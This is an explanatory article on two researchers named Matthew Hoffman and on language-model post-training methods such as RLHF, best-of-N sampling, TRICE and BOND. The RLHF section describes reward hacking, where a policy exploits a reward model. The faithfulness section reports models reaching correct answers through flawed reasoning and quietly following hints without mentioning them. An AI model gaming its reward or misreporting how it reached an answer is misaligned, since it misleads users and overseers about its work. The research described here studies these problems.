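# Matthew D. Hoffman, Matthew W. Hoffman and language-model post-training at Google DeepMind

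## The two Matthew Hoffmans and what each has worked on

Matthew D. Hoffman and Matthew W. Hoffman are machine-learning researchers who have both worked at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory, and published as "Matt Hoffman". Matthew D. Hoffman works mainly on statistical inference, which involves fitting probability models to data. Matthew W. Hoffman works mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their names also appear on papers about post-training, in which developers train a language model that can already predict text to follow instructions and behave as they want.

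The computer-science bibliography dblp keeps a separate record for each man. Matthew D. Hoffman's record (*Matthew Hoffman 0001*) includes TRICE (2023), a method for training step-by-step reasoning. Matthew W. Hoffman's record (*Matt Hoffman 0001*) includes BOND (2024), which trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers, and the 2024 report on Gemma 2, a family of language models whose weights Google publishes. These attributions are very likely correct, though dblp has confused the two men at least once.

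### The evidence for the attribution

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) does not show which Hoffman is its co-author. It lists "Matt Hoffman" with no middle initial, and the conference's page for the paper lists "Matthew Hoffman". His printed affiliation, Google DeepMind, fits either man. For Matthew W. Hoffman, dblp lists the University of British Columbia, Cambridge and Google DeepMind in London. For Matthew D. Hoffman, it lists only Princeton, Columbia and Adobe, but that list is out of date, since the title page of *Running Markov Chain Monte Carlo on Modern Hardware and Software* (Sountsov, Carroll and Hoffman, 2024) gives "Matthew D. Hoffman, Google DeepMind".

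The co-authors are much more informative. According to dblp, Matthew W. Hoffman had written with three of BOND's authors well before BOND: Bobak Shahriari from 2013, Abram Friesen from 2019 and Piotr Stańczyk from 2021. The strongest single piece of evidence is *Acme* (Hoffman, Shahriari and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software framework for reinforcement learning. Its expanded second version lists "Matthew W. Hoffman" as first author, along with 11 of BOND's 19 other authors. None of those 19 appears in dblp's record for Matthew D. Hoffman. The Gemma 2 report also lists a "Matt Hoffman" and at least 14 of the 19, though its author list is far longer.

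ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, mixes the two men's work, so readers can easily credit a paper to the wrong one. Its page for "Hoffman, Matthew" lists 18 publications. According to dblp, nine are by Matthew W. Hoffman, eight are by Matthew D. Hoffman and one, on image segmentation, is by neither. BOND is listed first, a few lines above papers on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Matthew D. Hoffman's best-known subject. A second page, for "Hoffman, Matt", lists four papers, two by each man.

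dblp mistakenly lists *Synthesizing Diverse, High-Quality Audio Textures* (Antognini, Hoffman and Weiss, 2018) under Matthew W. Hoffman. The author biography at the end of the paper is Matthew D. Hoffman's, and Google's listing of the conference version, *Audio Texture Synthesis with Random Neural Networks* (Antognini and Hoffman, 2019), also gives the middle initial D. This mistake is a reason for some caution about attributing BOND to Matthew W. Hoffman, but BOND's co-authors point firmly to him. Co-authorship could not have identified the right Hoffman for the audio paper, because neither Antognini nor Weiss appears elsewhere in either man's record. The BOND attribution still rests on a third party's record and inference from co-authors, not on a homepage or author profile where he lists the paper, so it seems fair to call it very likely, but not certain.

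### Matthew D. Hoffman: sampling and variational inference

Matthew D. Hoffman's earliest papers, from 2006, are about synthesising and analysing music. DeepAI's profile of him lists a doctorate in computer science at Princeton from 2004 to 2010, then positions in Columbia's statistics department, at Adobe from 2012 to 2016 and at Google since 2016. The profile is an aggregator page, so it is a weak source for dates. The biography in the 2018 audio paper describes him as a co-creator of Stan, a widely used statistical modelling package.

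He is best known for two methods that address the same problem. A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior distribution over unknown quantities θ, observes data y, and wants the posterior p(θ | y), the distribution of the unknowns given the data. For most interesting models nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so statisticians either draw samples from it or approximate it with a simpler distribution.

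The No-U-Turn Sampler, which he introduced with Andrew Gelman in 2011, draws samples from the posterior. It builds on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current guess at θ as a particle on a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. In Sountsov and colleagues' code for the procedure, each round starts by giving the particle a random momentum. The algorithm then simulates its motion in small steps, using the gradient of the log-posterior as the force. It calculates the particle's energy, which is half the squared momentum minus the log-posterior, before and after the motion. If the energy has not risen, the particle stays at the new point. If it has risen by Δ, the particle stays there with probability e^(−Δ) and otherwise returns to where it started. This lets the sampler make long moves that it seldom rejects, but the user must choose how many steps to simulate. With too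 few, the particle stays near its starting point, and with too many it curves back, which wastes computation. The No-U-Turn Sampler removes this choice. It extends the path forwards and backwards in time, doubling its length each time, and stops when further motion would bring the two ends closer together. It then picks a point from the path in a way that keeps the samples faithful to the posterior.

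The newer No-U-Turn Sampler is meant to spare people the hand-tuning that plain Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs, but it is slower. Sountsov and colleagues compared the two on a regression model of 1,000 credit records, with 64 sampling runs in parallel on a graphics processor. They got about 3,700 effectively independent samples per second from the No-U-Turn Sampler and about 10,000 from plain Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They call this benchmark unrealistic because they had tuned the plain version by hand and did not count the time that took.

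Stochastic variational inference, published in 2013 with David Blei, Chong Wang and John Paisley, takes the approximate route. Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions q and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Take a topic model of a million news articles, where each topic is a distribution over words and each article mixes several topics. The older algorithms went through all million articles before revising the topics once. The stochastic version draws a single article (or a small batch), works out its mixture under the current topics, and asks what the topics would look like if the whole collection consisted of copies of that article. If λ stands for the current settings of q for the topics and λ̂ for the answer to that question, the update is

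λ ← (1 − ρ)λ + ρλ̂,

where the step size ρ shrinks over time. Any one step is noisy, but on average the steps head in the right direction, and the topics start improving after a handful of articles. That made Bayesian models practical for very large collections.

At Google he continued to work on inference, now often combining it with neural networks. A 2017 paper listed on Google Research's page for *Matthew D. Hoffman* describes a way to train deep models with hidden variables by sampling those variables instead of using the standard variational approximation. The models fitted held-out data better and produced sharper images, though the method required extra computation, described in the abstract as significant but not prohibitive. TRICE applies much the same idea to a language model's reasoning. His latest recorded affiliation is Google DeepMind, listed on the November 2024 chapter with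 Sountsov and Carroll.

### Matthew W. Hoffman: optimisation and reinforcement learning

Matthew W. Hoffman took his first degree at the University of Washington and his doctorate at the University of British Columbia in 2013, then joined Cambridge as a postdoctoral researcher that July, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's page *matthew w. hoffman*. His early work treated reinforcement learning as a problem of statistical inference, an approach he described in a talk at British Columbia, *Using inference to solve reinforcement learning and control problems*. One of his papers from 2007 has Markov chain Monte Carlo in its title, so subject matter alone is not a safe way to tell the two men apart.

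He then spent several years on Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate, such as the accuracy of a neural network as a function of its training settings. The method puts a prior on what the function might look like, updates it after each evaluation, and uses the result to decide where to evaluate next. His Python package for this, *pybo* on GitHub, picks points that should yield information about the function and its maximum. In a 2014 paper, he, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Zoubin Ghahramani defined information precisely, as the expected reduction in uncertainty about the maximum's location, measured by entropy. Their method, which they called predictive entropy search, evaluates next at the point where this reduction is largest.

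At DeepMind he worked on Acme, a framework for building reinforcement-learning agents that Google DeepMind announced in June 2020. By then reinforcement-learning systems had become so large that researchers often had to rewrite a single-machine prototype to run it on many machines. Hoffman and colleagues split an agent into three parts: an actor that chooses actions and records what happens, a replay store that holds those records, and a learner that uses them to improve the agent's behaviour. The same parts can run in a single process or across many machines, so a researcher writes the algorithm once. In the blog post introducing the framework, Hoffman, Shahriari and colleagues reported that on small tasks, running even four actors in parallel cut the time it took to learn the best behaviour by more than half. The second version of the Acme paper added more algorithms that learn from fixed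 datasets or from demonstrations.

There is no known talk, interview, post or signed letter in which either man comments on aligning language models, but this is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Post-training in outline

Much of Acme's vocabulary carries over to language models. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. For a language model, the policy, written π(y | x), is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) counts everything after the large first round of training on web text as post-training.

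Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People or stronger models write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to those responses. The model learns the format and manner of a helpful answer, but the examples don't show it which of two passable answers is better. The fine-tuned model then commonly serves as the reference policy, π_ref, the fixed starting point for later training.

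A reward model supplies the missing signal. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Training then fits a second model that gives each response a score r(x, y), usually on the assumption that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. A single score means little on its own because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 points to every response to a prompt wouldn't change the probabilities.

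Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains the policy to score well. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the reward model as taking the place of the environment: the language model acts by writing a response, and the reward model returns the reward. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, and a policy that pushes hard enough will find responses that score highly without being good. This is reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that training maximises

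E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the policy's own responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average, again over the policy's responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The policy that maximises this expression multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives two possible replies equal probability and the first scores one point higher. With β = 1 the best policy chooses the first reply 73% of the time, and with β = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. A weaker penalty increases both the reward and the drift from the reference policy, so researchers often compare methods on both, as Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) do in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*.

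KL divergence is not symmetric, which matters a good deal for BOND. If the policy chooses between those two replies 90 to 10 and the reference policy 50 to 50, the divergence is 0.37 when averaged over the policy's responses and 0.51 when averaged over the reference policy's. The first version penalizes a policy for producing responses that the reference policy rarely produces, while the second penalizes it for no longer producing responses that the reference policy often produces.

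Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's answers without further training. It draws N responses, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. With N = 4, the chance that this response comes from the top tenth of what the model would write is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%; with N = 16 it is about 81%. Only the ranking of the responses matters, not the scale of the reward model's scores. The drawback is that the model must generate N responses to every user's question. BOND tries to train a policy that needs only one attempt to write the kind of response Best-of-N would select.

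Chain of thought works on a different part of the problem. The model writes out a rationale, meaning its reasoning steps, before it gives an answer, which helps with arithmetic and other questions that take several steps. If z stands for the rationale, the probability of answer y to question x is a sum over every rationale the model might have written:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

Nobody can compute that sum because there are far too many possible rationales. Datasets of questions and correct answers are plentiful, but good written rationales are expensive to collect. The rationale is therefore what statisticians call a hidden variable, and training a model to produce good rationales from answers alone is an inference problem.

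## Training a model's reasoning from correct answers alone

TRICE trains a language model to reason step by step when the training data contains questions and correct answers but no worked solutions. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. Du Phan and Matthew D. Hoffman contributed equally and chose the order of their names at random. Unlike with BOND, it is clear which Hoffman co-wrote this paper, because the title page prints his middle initial and the paper's NeurIPS page gives his name as Matthew Douglas Hoffman.

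### The objective and its gradient

TRICE tries to raise the probability that the model reaches the correct answer y to question x by any line of reasoning. Let c(z, y) be 1 if the rationale z ends in the answer y, and 0 otherwise. The rationale includes its closing line, such as "the answer is (A)", so a simple text search can compute c. The objective, averaged over the training questions, is

log p(y | x) = log Σ p(z | x) · c(z, y).

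The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of what is inside it, divided by what is inside it. The gradient of p(z | x) also equals p(z | x) times the gradient of its own logarithm. Together these give

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ [p(z | x) · c(z, y) / p(y | x)] · ∇ log p(z | x).

By Bayes' rule, the part in square brackets is p(z | x, y), the posterior over rationales. This is the distribution of the model's rationales for the question, given that they lead to the correct answer. Suppose a model can write four rationales, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second and fourth lead to the correct answer. Their posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the other two have probability 0. Following the gradient means drawing rationales from the posterior and training the model to make them more likely.

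### The algorithm

The obvious way to draw from the posterior is to sample rationales until one ends correctly. On a question that the model gets right 1% of the time, that takes 100 attempts on average. TRICE spreads the attempts over the whole of training instead. It begins by storing one rationale for every question, right or wrong, and then repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of questions and look up their stored rationales.
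2. Have the current model write a new rationale for each question, without seeing the answer.
3. Wherever the new rationale ends in the correct answer, store it in place of the old one.
4. Adjust the model to make the stored rationales more likely, skipping any question whose stored rationale is still wrong.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of Markov-chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a difficult distribution by making repeated random changes to a current sample. The rule for accepting a change must preserve the target distribution. Under the standard Metropolis–Hastings rule, when the model itself proposes a new rationale z̃, the probability of replacing the stored rationale z simplifies to the smaller of 1 and c(z̃, y) / c(z, y). If z is correct, this probability is 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for a wrong one, so accepting a proposal only if its answer is right applies the rule exactly.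 The energy test in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is another case of the same rule.

The guarantee has a weakness because the posterior shifts whenever the model changes, so a stored rationale may become one that the current model would rarely write. Replacing it takes 1 / p(y | x) attempts on average, which is two for a question the model answers correctly half the time and 100 for one it answers correctly 1% of the time. Stored rationales therefore tend to be most outdated on hard questions. Phan and colleagues expect the resulting bias to shrink as accuracy rises and the learning rate falls.

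The basic version discards every wrong rationale. TRICE uses them through a control variate, a quantity with a known average of zero that is subtracted from a noisy estimate to reduce its noise. The gradient of log p(z̃ | x) averages zero because probabilities must sum to one, so the model cannot make all its rationales more likely at once. TRICE subtracts β times this gradient, where β estimates the model's chance of being right. It calculates β from the other questions in the batch so that β does not depend on the current proposal.

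If a model is right 80% of the time, a correct proposal contributes only 0.2 of its gradient, because it becomes the stored rationale and its gradient is added in full, then subtracted with a weight of 0.8. After a wrong proposal, the update adds the full gradient of the old stored rationale and subtracts 0.8 of the wrong proposal's gradient, which moves the model towards reasoning that worked and away from reasoning that has just failed.

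The correction leaves the average update unchanged. If 80% of proposals are correct, and g₊ and g₋ are the average gradients of correct and wrong rationales, then 0.8g₊ + 0.2g₋ = 0, so g₋ = −4g₊. Correct proposals contribute 0.8 × 0.2g₊ = 0.16g₊, and wrong ones contribute 0.2 × (g₊ + 3.2g₊) = 0.84g₊, for a total of g₊. The 20% of proposals that are wrong therefore supply 84% of the expected update. The noise falls towards zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy on the training set. Early in training, when most proposals are wrong and a wrong one carries little information, β is close to zero, so the correction has little effect.

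### STaR and the choice of objective

The closest competing method to TRICE was the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. As Phan and colleagues describe it, STaR has the model write its most likely rationale for each question. If that rationale leads to a wrong answer, the model writes another after being shown the correct one. STaR then trains the model for many steps on the rationales that led to correct answers before collecting a new set.

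Phan and colleagues interpret STaR as approximately maximising expected accuracy, p(y | x), whereas TRICE maximises its logarithm. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so STaR weights each question by the model's current chance of answering it correctly. A question with a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.01 and one with a 50% chance gets 0.5, while TRICE gives both a weight of 1. Because TRICE uses the logarithm, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% increases its objective as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

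The logarithm may not always be the better choice. A developer who only cares how many questions the model gets right might reasonably prefer expected accuracy, and a question with a wrong answer key affects training much more under the logarithm. But STaR did seem to stop making progress on hard questions in the experiments. By the end of training it could produce a correct rationale for only 80.2% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 98.8% for TRICE. STaR had also nearly memorised a single set of rationales on 19 of 27 other tasks, so each new round tended to produce the same rationales as the last.

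### Why the authors rejected variational methods

Variational methods are hard to apply when the hidden variable is a string of discrete words, so Phan and colleagues did not use stochastic variational inference, which Matthew D. Hoffman had worked on earlier, and tried reweighted wake-sleep instead. In this method, a guide model receives the answer and generates rationales, and training weights each correct rationale by p(z | x) / q(z | x, y), where q is the guide's probability.

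The method failed in two ways. In some runs the rationales shrank until they were empty. The weight is a product of one factor per token (a word or piece of a word), and most factors are slightly below 1. If every factor were 0.98, a 50-token rationale would have a weight of 0.36 and a 200-token one 0.02, so training favours short rationales regardless of quality. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the guide copied the ordinary model's reasoning almost to the end and added the correct answer. In one example about renovating a house, the guide calculated a loss of $10,000 and then answered $70,000. In one run the KL divergence between guide and model was about 0.6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) over the reasoning and about 42.5 over the final answer.

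### What the 2023 experiments found

Phan and colleagues used prompt tuning on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model of the time. They trained a short sequence of input vectors placed before each question and left the model's weights unchanged. They tested the method on GSM8K, which has 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions, and on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, most with 150 training and 100 test questions. For most runs, they "bootstrapped" the starting prompt by filling it with a few of the model's own rationales that had reached the correct answer. For the rejection-sampling baseline, they drew four new rationales per question and trained on those that reached the correct answer, with a batch a quarter of the size to keep compute equal.

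| Method | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE, no control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| TRICE, started from human examples | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Tuning on answers, no reasoning | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Tuning on human-written rationales | – | 58.6 |

The BIG-Bench Hard results favour TRICE, and the control variate accounts for five points of its score. However, TRICE scored 72.8%, only slightly more than the 70.4% for answering with no reasoning. The starting prompt mattered a great deal on a few tasks. On multi-step arithmetic, TRICE scored 2% with a bootstrapped prompt and 59% with human examples.

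On GSM8K, rejection sampling beat bootstrapped TRICE by about three points and scored within three test questions of the version started from human examples. It also led by 87.0% to 82.3% when the researchers took the most common of 40 sampled answers. These results contradict part of the claim in the paper's discussion that TRICE outperforms direct tuning, STaR and rejection sampling on the benchmarks tested. The results do support a claim about speed, since TRICE reached high accuracy on the training questions much sooner. The researchers caution that they tried only one model and only prompt tuning.

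### Later work and reinforcement learning

By 2025 the usual way to train reasoning was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which gives the model a reward of 1 for an answer that passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. This maximises expected accuracy, as STaR does. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, showed that this objective favours easier questions, and described the bias as previously unnoticed. Phan and colleagues had criticised STaR for the same bias two years earlier in their paper on TRICE, though Zhou and colleagues extended the analysis to GRPO, a popular algorithm that divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of attempts.

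*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same gradient identity as TRICE and makes the link to reinforcement learning exact. With p for the chance of success,

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

where (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives p − 1, so maximising it amounts to maximising expected accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning is thus a first-order approximation to TRICE's objective. The paper's own method, MaxRL, keeps more terms as the number of attempts grows, and the change to the code is tiny. Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the gradients of the successful attempts and divides by the number of attempts, MaxRL divides by the number of successes. The weights on ∇ log p for the hard and middling questions from before are as follows.

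| Objective | Weight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | p | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GRPO | √(p / (1 − p)) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Log-likelihood (TRICE) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging over successes is essentially the rejection sampling that did so well on GSM8K in 2023. It gets no training signal from a question when every attempt fails, whereas TRICE can still train on a stored success, though that success may be stale. In tests on two Qwen3 models with 16 attempts per question, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks, but its larger gain was in the variety of its answers. GRPO-trained models often did worse than the untrained model when allowed many tries at a problem, and MaxRL mostly avoided this. *RL2ML* (2026) develops further objectives between expected accuracy and log-likelihood.

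Zhou and colleagues returned to the variational methods that the TRICE team had abandoned. They trained a guide that sees the answer, and they too worried that it would leak the answer into the reasoning. To prevent this, they trained the guide on rationales that the ordinary model wrote without the answer, weighting each by how often it led to a correct one. They also replaced the product of per-token factors with their geometric mean, which should remove the penalty on length. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, their method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 51.4% for plain fine-tuning on the same data. That data included long worked solutions from stronger models, so the model did not learn from answers alone.

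Another difficulty with using a guide, described in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025), is that the model trains on reasoning written with the answer in view but must later reason without it. TRICE largely avoids this because the model generates all its proposals without seeing the answer. Phan and colleagues had already encountered a version of this problem on GSM8K, where filling the initial memory with rationales written with the answer in view slowed training and worsened the results.

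Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, credit TRICE as one inspiration for JEPO, a method for answers too long to check automatically, such as proofs. JEPO has no guide and no stored rationales. It rewards a rationale according to the log-probability that the model then gives to the reference answer. The average of these log-probabilities can never exceed the logarithm of the average probability, which is TRICE's objective, so JEPO raises a lower bound on that objective. The bound can be loose. If the reference answer has probability 0.9 after one rationale and 0.1 after another, equally likely one, the objective is log 0.5, or −0.69, and the bound is −1.20. Averaging several rationales' probabilities before taking the logarithm narrows the gap. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO matched reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on checkable mathematics and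 beat supervised fine-tuning on proofs. The proof comparison measured the probability the model gave to the reference proofs, not whether it could write valid ones.

### Whether correct answers produce faithful reasoning

None of these objectives directly rewards sound reasoning. In the four-rationale example, the 0.1 rationale receives a quarter of the weight even if it was a lucky guess. Phan and colleagues give real examples, including a puzzle in which loquats are the cheapest of three fruits and plums cost less than apples. The trained model wrote that apples cost more than plums but less than loquats, which would put apples in the middle, yet it correctly answered that plums were in the middle. They found such cases much less often on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, which are harder to guess than multiple-choice letters. But they did not formally evaluate the quality of the rationales,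 and they warned that users might take the mere existence of a rationale as evidence that the answer is true.

Later measurements suggest that the problem is common. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the language model Qwen3-32B as a judge and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of three models' solutions with correct answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), with Claude as the judge, reports 26% for one mathematics model. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on answers alone, its accuracy rose steadily but the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed near 30%, roughly as one would expect when the update treats every correct answer alike. These flawed solutions helped the model early in training, when it could seldom produce a fully sound one, but held it back later. Penalising them led to higher final accuracy on a competition mathematics test.

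Even sound steps may not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting a model's reasoning short at successive points and forcing it to answer. If the answer hardly changes, it depends little on the reasoning. They also gave the reasoning to a second model, with the answer removed, and checked whether it reached the same conclusion with and without the question. Across 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, training Qwen2.5-3B on answers alone lowered the causal importance of the reasoning in 19 and its sufficiency for the second model in 17. On tasks that ended with low scores on both measures, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the written reasoning may have been unnecessary.

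A model can also use a shortcut without mentioning it. In an arithmetic experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), each problem came with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the model to follow the hints, including wrong ones, but the model seldom mentioned them. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that found faithfulness as low as 25% for a Claude model and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and that training on outcomes improved it only modestly before progress levelled off.

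The problem seems fixable, at least on small models. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with near-zero scores and first fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. After the usual reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy was also higher. Adding either of their two measures to the reward also improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy or requiring worked explanations.

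## How BOND trains a model to imitate best-of-N sampling

TRICE needs questions whose answers a program can check. A request for a summary or a cover letter has no single correct answer, so developers usually rely on a reward model's scores instead. Best-of-N sampling tends to increase reward a lot with little drift from the reference policy, but each use takes about N times as much computation. It also delays responses. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) points out that a system can't choose between candidates until they are complete, so it can't start sending a response while the model is still writing it, which rules out live voice conversation.

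BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, moves the cost to training. Distillation here means training a model to reproduce the output of a slower procedure.

### The best-of-N distribution

Let q(y) be the reward quantile of a response y, meaning the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than y. Suppose for now that no two draws ever tie. Best-of-N sampling returns y if one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. Any of the N draws could be the one that produces y, and each of the others scores lower with probability q(y), so

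π_BoN(y) = N · π_ref(y) · q(y)^(N−1).

With N = 4, a response at quantile 0.9 becomes about 2.9 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, one at the median becomes half as likely, and one at quantile 0.1 becomes only 0.004 times as likely. Responses above quantile 0.63 become more likely, and those below it become less likely. With N = 16, this threshold rises to 0.83, so more than four-fifths of the reference policy's responses become less likely.

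Language models do sometimes write the same response twice, especially when responses are short. The theorem that Sessa and colleagues prove allows for this by replacing the factor N with

1 + s + s² + … + s^(N−1),

where s is the share of responses that score strictly lower than y, divided by q(y). The sum always lies between 1 and N, and it is close to N for a good response that the model seldom repeats. The correction matters most at the bottom. If the worst possible response has probability 0.1, best-of-4 returns it only when all four draws produce it, which has probability 0.0001. The simpler formula gives 0.0004. Sessa and colleagues found that the correction made little difference in practice and left it out of their training reward.

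The best-of-N distribution moves away from the reference policy quite slowly as N grows. The usual formula for the KL divergence between them is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give this as an upper limit that the divergence reaches when rewards are continuous. Otherwise the formula can be far too high, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. If the reference policy chooses between two replies with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

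### Best-of-N as a form of RLHF

Best-of-N sampling looks quite different from RLHF, but the two can have exactly the same solution. Recall that the best policy for KL-penalised RLHF reweights the reference policy by e^(r/β). Take the logarithm of the quantile as the reward, r = log q(y), and set the penalty strength β to 1/(N − 1). Then

e^(r/β) = e^((N−1) · log q(y)) = q(y)^(N−1),

which is the best-of-N weighting. The average of q^(N−1) over the reference policy's responses is 1/N, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one supplies the missing factor of N. Choosing N therefore amounts to choosing a penalty: β is 1 for best-of-2, 1/3 for best-of-4 and 1/15 for best-of-16.

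One line of the BOND paper gives the reward as the estimated quantile rather than its logarithm. This is probably a mistake, because the equivalence needs the logarithm and the paper's later sections use it.

Like best-of-N sampling, the log-quantile reward depends only on how responses rank. If a reward model gives three responses scores of 1, 2 and 3, changing the last score to 300 does not affect BOND, whereas in ordinary RLHF with β = 1 it would make the third response almost certain. A drawback is that when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, BOND penalises the lowest-ranked ones as heavily as if they were terrible.

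The reward also penalises bad responses more than it rewards good ones. A median response gets log 0.5, or −0.69, and the best possible response gets 0, so improving on the median gains at most 0.69, while falling from the median to quantile 0.01 loses 3.9. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this asymmetry and the reliance on rank make BOND less prone to reward over-optimisation.

### Two directions of KL divergence

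BOND uses KL divergence to measure how far the policy is from the best-of-N distribution, and each direction of the divergence leads to a different kind of training.

The forward KL, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), averages over the responses that best-of-N sampling would return. Only the part involving log π depends on the policy, so the gradient is

−E[∇ log π(y)], with y drawn from π_BoN.

In practice, this means running best-of-N sampling on the training prompts and fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring responses. This is close to the rejection-sampling baseline in the TRICE experiments, except that it selects responses by reward-model score instead of by checking them against an answer key.

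The backward KL, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's own responses. Substituting the formula for π_BoN gives

KL(π ‖ π_BoN) = E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))] − (N − 1) · E[log q(y)] − log N.

Apart from the constant, this is −(N − 1) times the RLHF objective with the log-quantile reward, so minimising it is ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy generates a response, and the trainer calculates its log quantile minus the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The update makes the response more likely if the result is above the average for the other responses in the batch, and less likely if it is below.

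The true quantile is unknown, so Sessa and colleagues estimate it by drawing responses from the reference policy and calculating the share that score no higher than the response in question. They used 16 draws per prompt in their first experiments. Low quantiles are hard to estimate this way. A response at quantile 0.1 has a 19% chance of scoring below all 16 draws, which gives an estimate of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an implementation needs some kind of floor. Sessa and colleagues also tried training a second language model to predict the quantile from the prompt and response. This model can apply what it learns from one prompt to similar ones, whereas the counting method needs new draws for each prompt.

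Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the best-of-N distribution perfectly. A real policy can't, so the choice between them matters because they penalize mistakes differently. For example, the best-of-N distribution might give 49.5% each to two good summaries, A and B, and 1% to a bad one, C. One policy might nearly always write A, while another might spread its responses too widely.

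| Policy's probabilities for A, B and C | Forward KL | Backward KL | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| 35%, 35%, 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The forward KL is much lower for the spread-out policy, even though that policy writes the bad summary 30% of the time. The backward KL is lower for the policy that has almost stopped writing B. In general, training with the forward KL can leave too much probability on poor responses, while training with the backward KL can make a model's output repetitive.

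BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two, which Sessa and colleagues call the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − w) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_BoN).

Sessa and colleagues mostly use w = 0.5, which penalises both kinds of mistake but doesn't eliminate either. In the example, the average is still lower for the policy that often writes C. Amini and colleagues independently proposed training towards the same best-of-N distribution, but Sessa and colleagues note that the other method uses only the backward KL and a fixed N.

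### Why a moving anchor replaces a large N

Choosing a large N to get a large improvement causes several problems. Drawing each training example from the best-of-N distribution for the forward KL requires generating N responses. Errors in the estimated quantile also grow quickly with N, because the formula raises the quantile to the power N − 1. Overestimating a quantile by 10% inflates the response's weight by a third with N = 4, but about fourfold with N = 16 and 400-fold with N = 64. N also sets the strength of the penalty, so too large a value leads to reward over-optimisation, which the developer may discover only after the training run.

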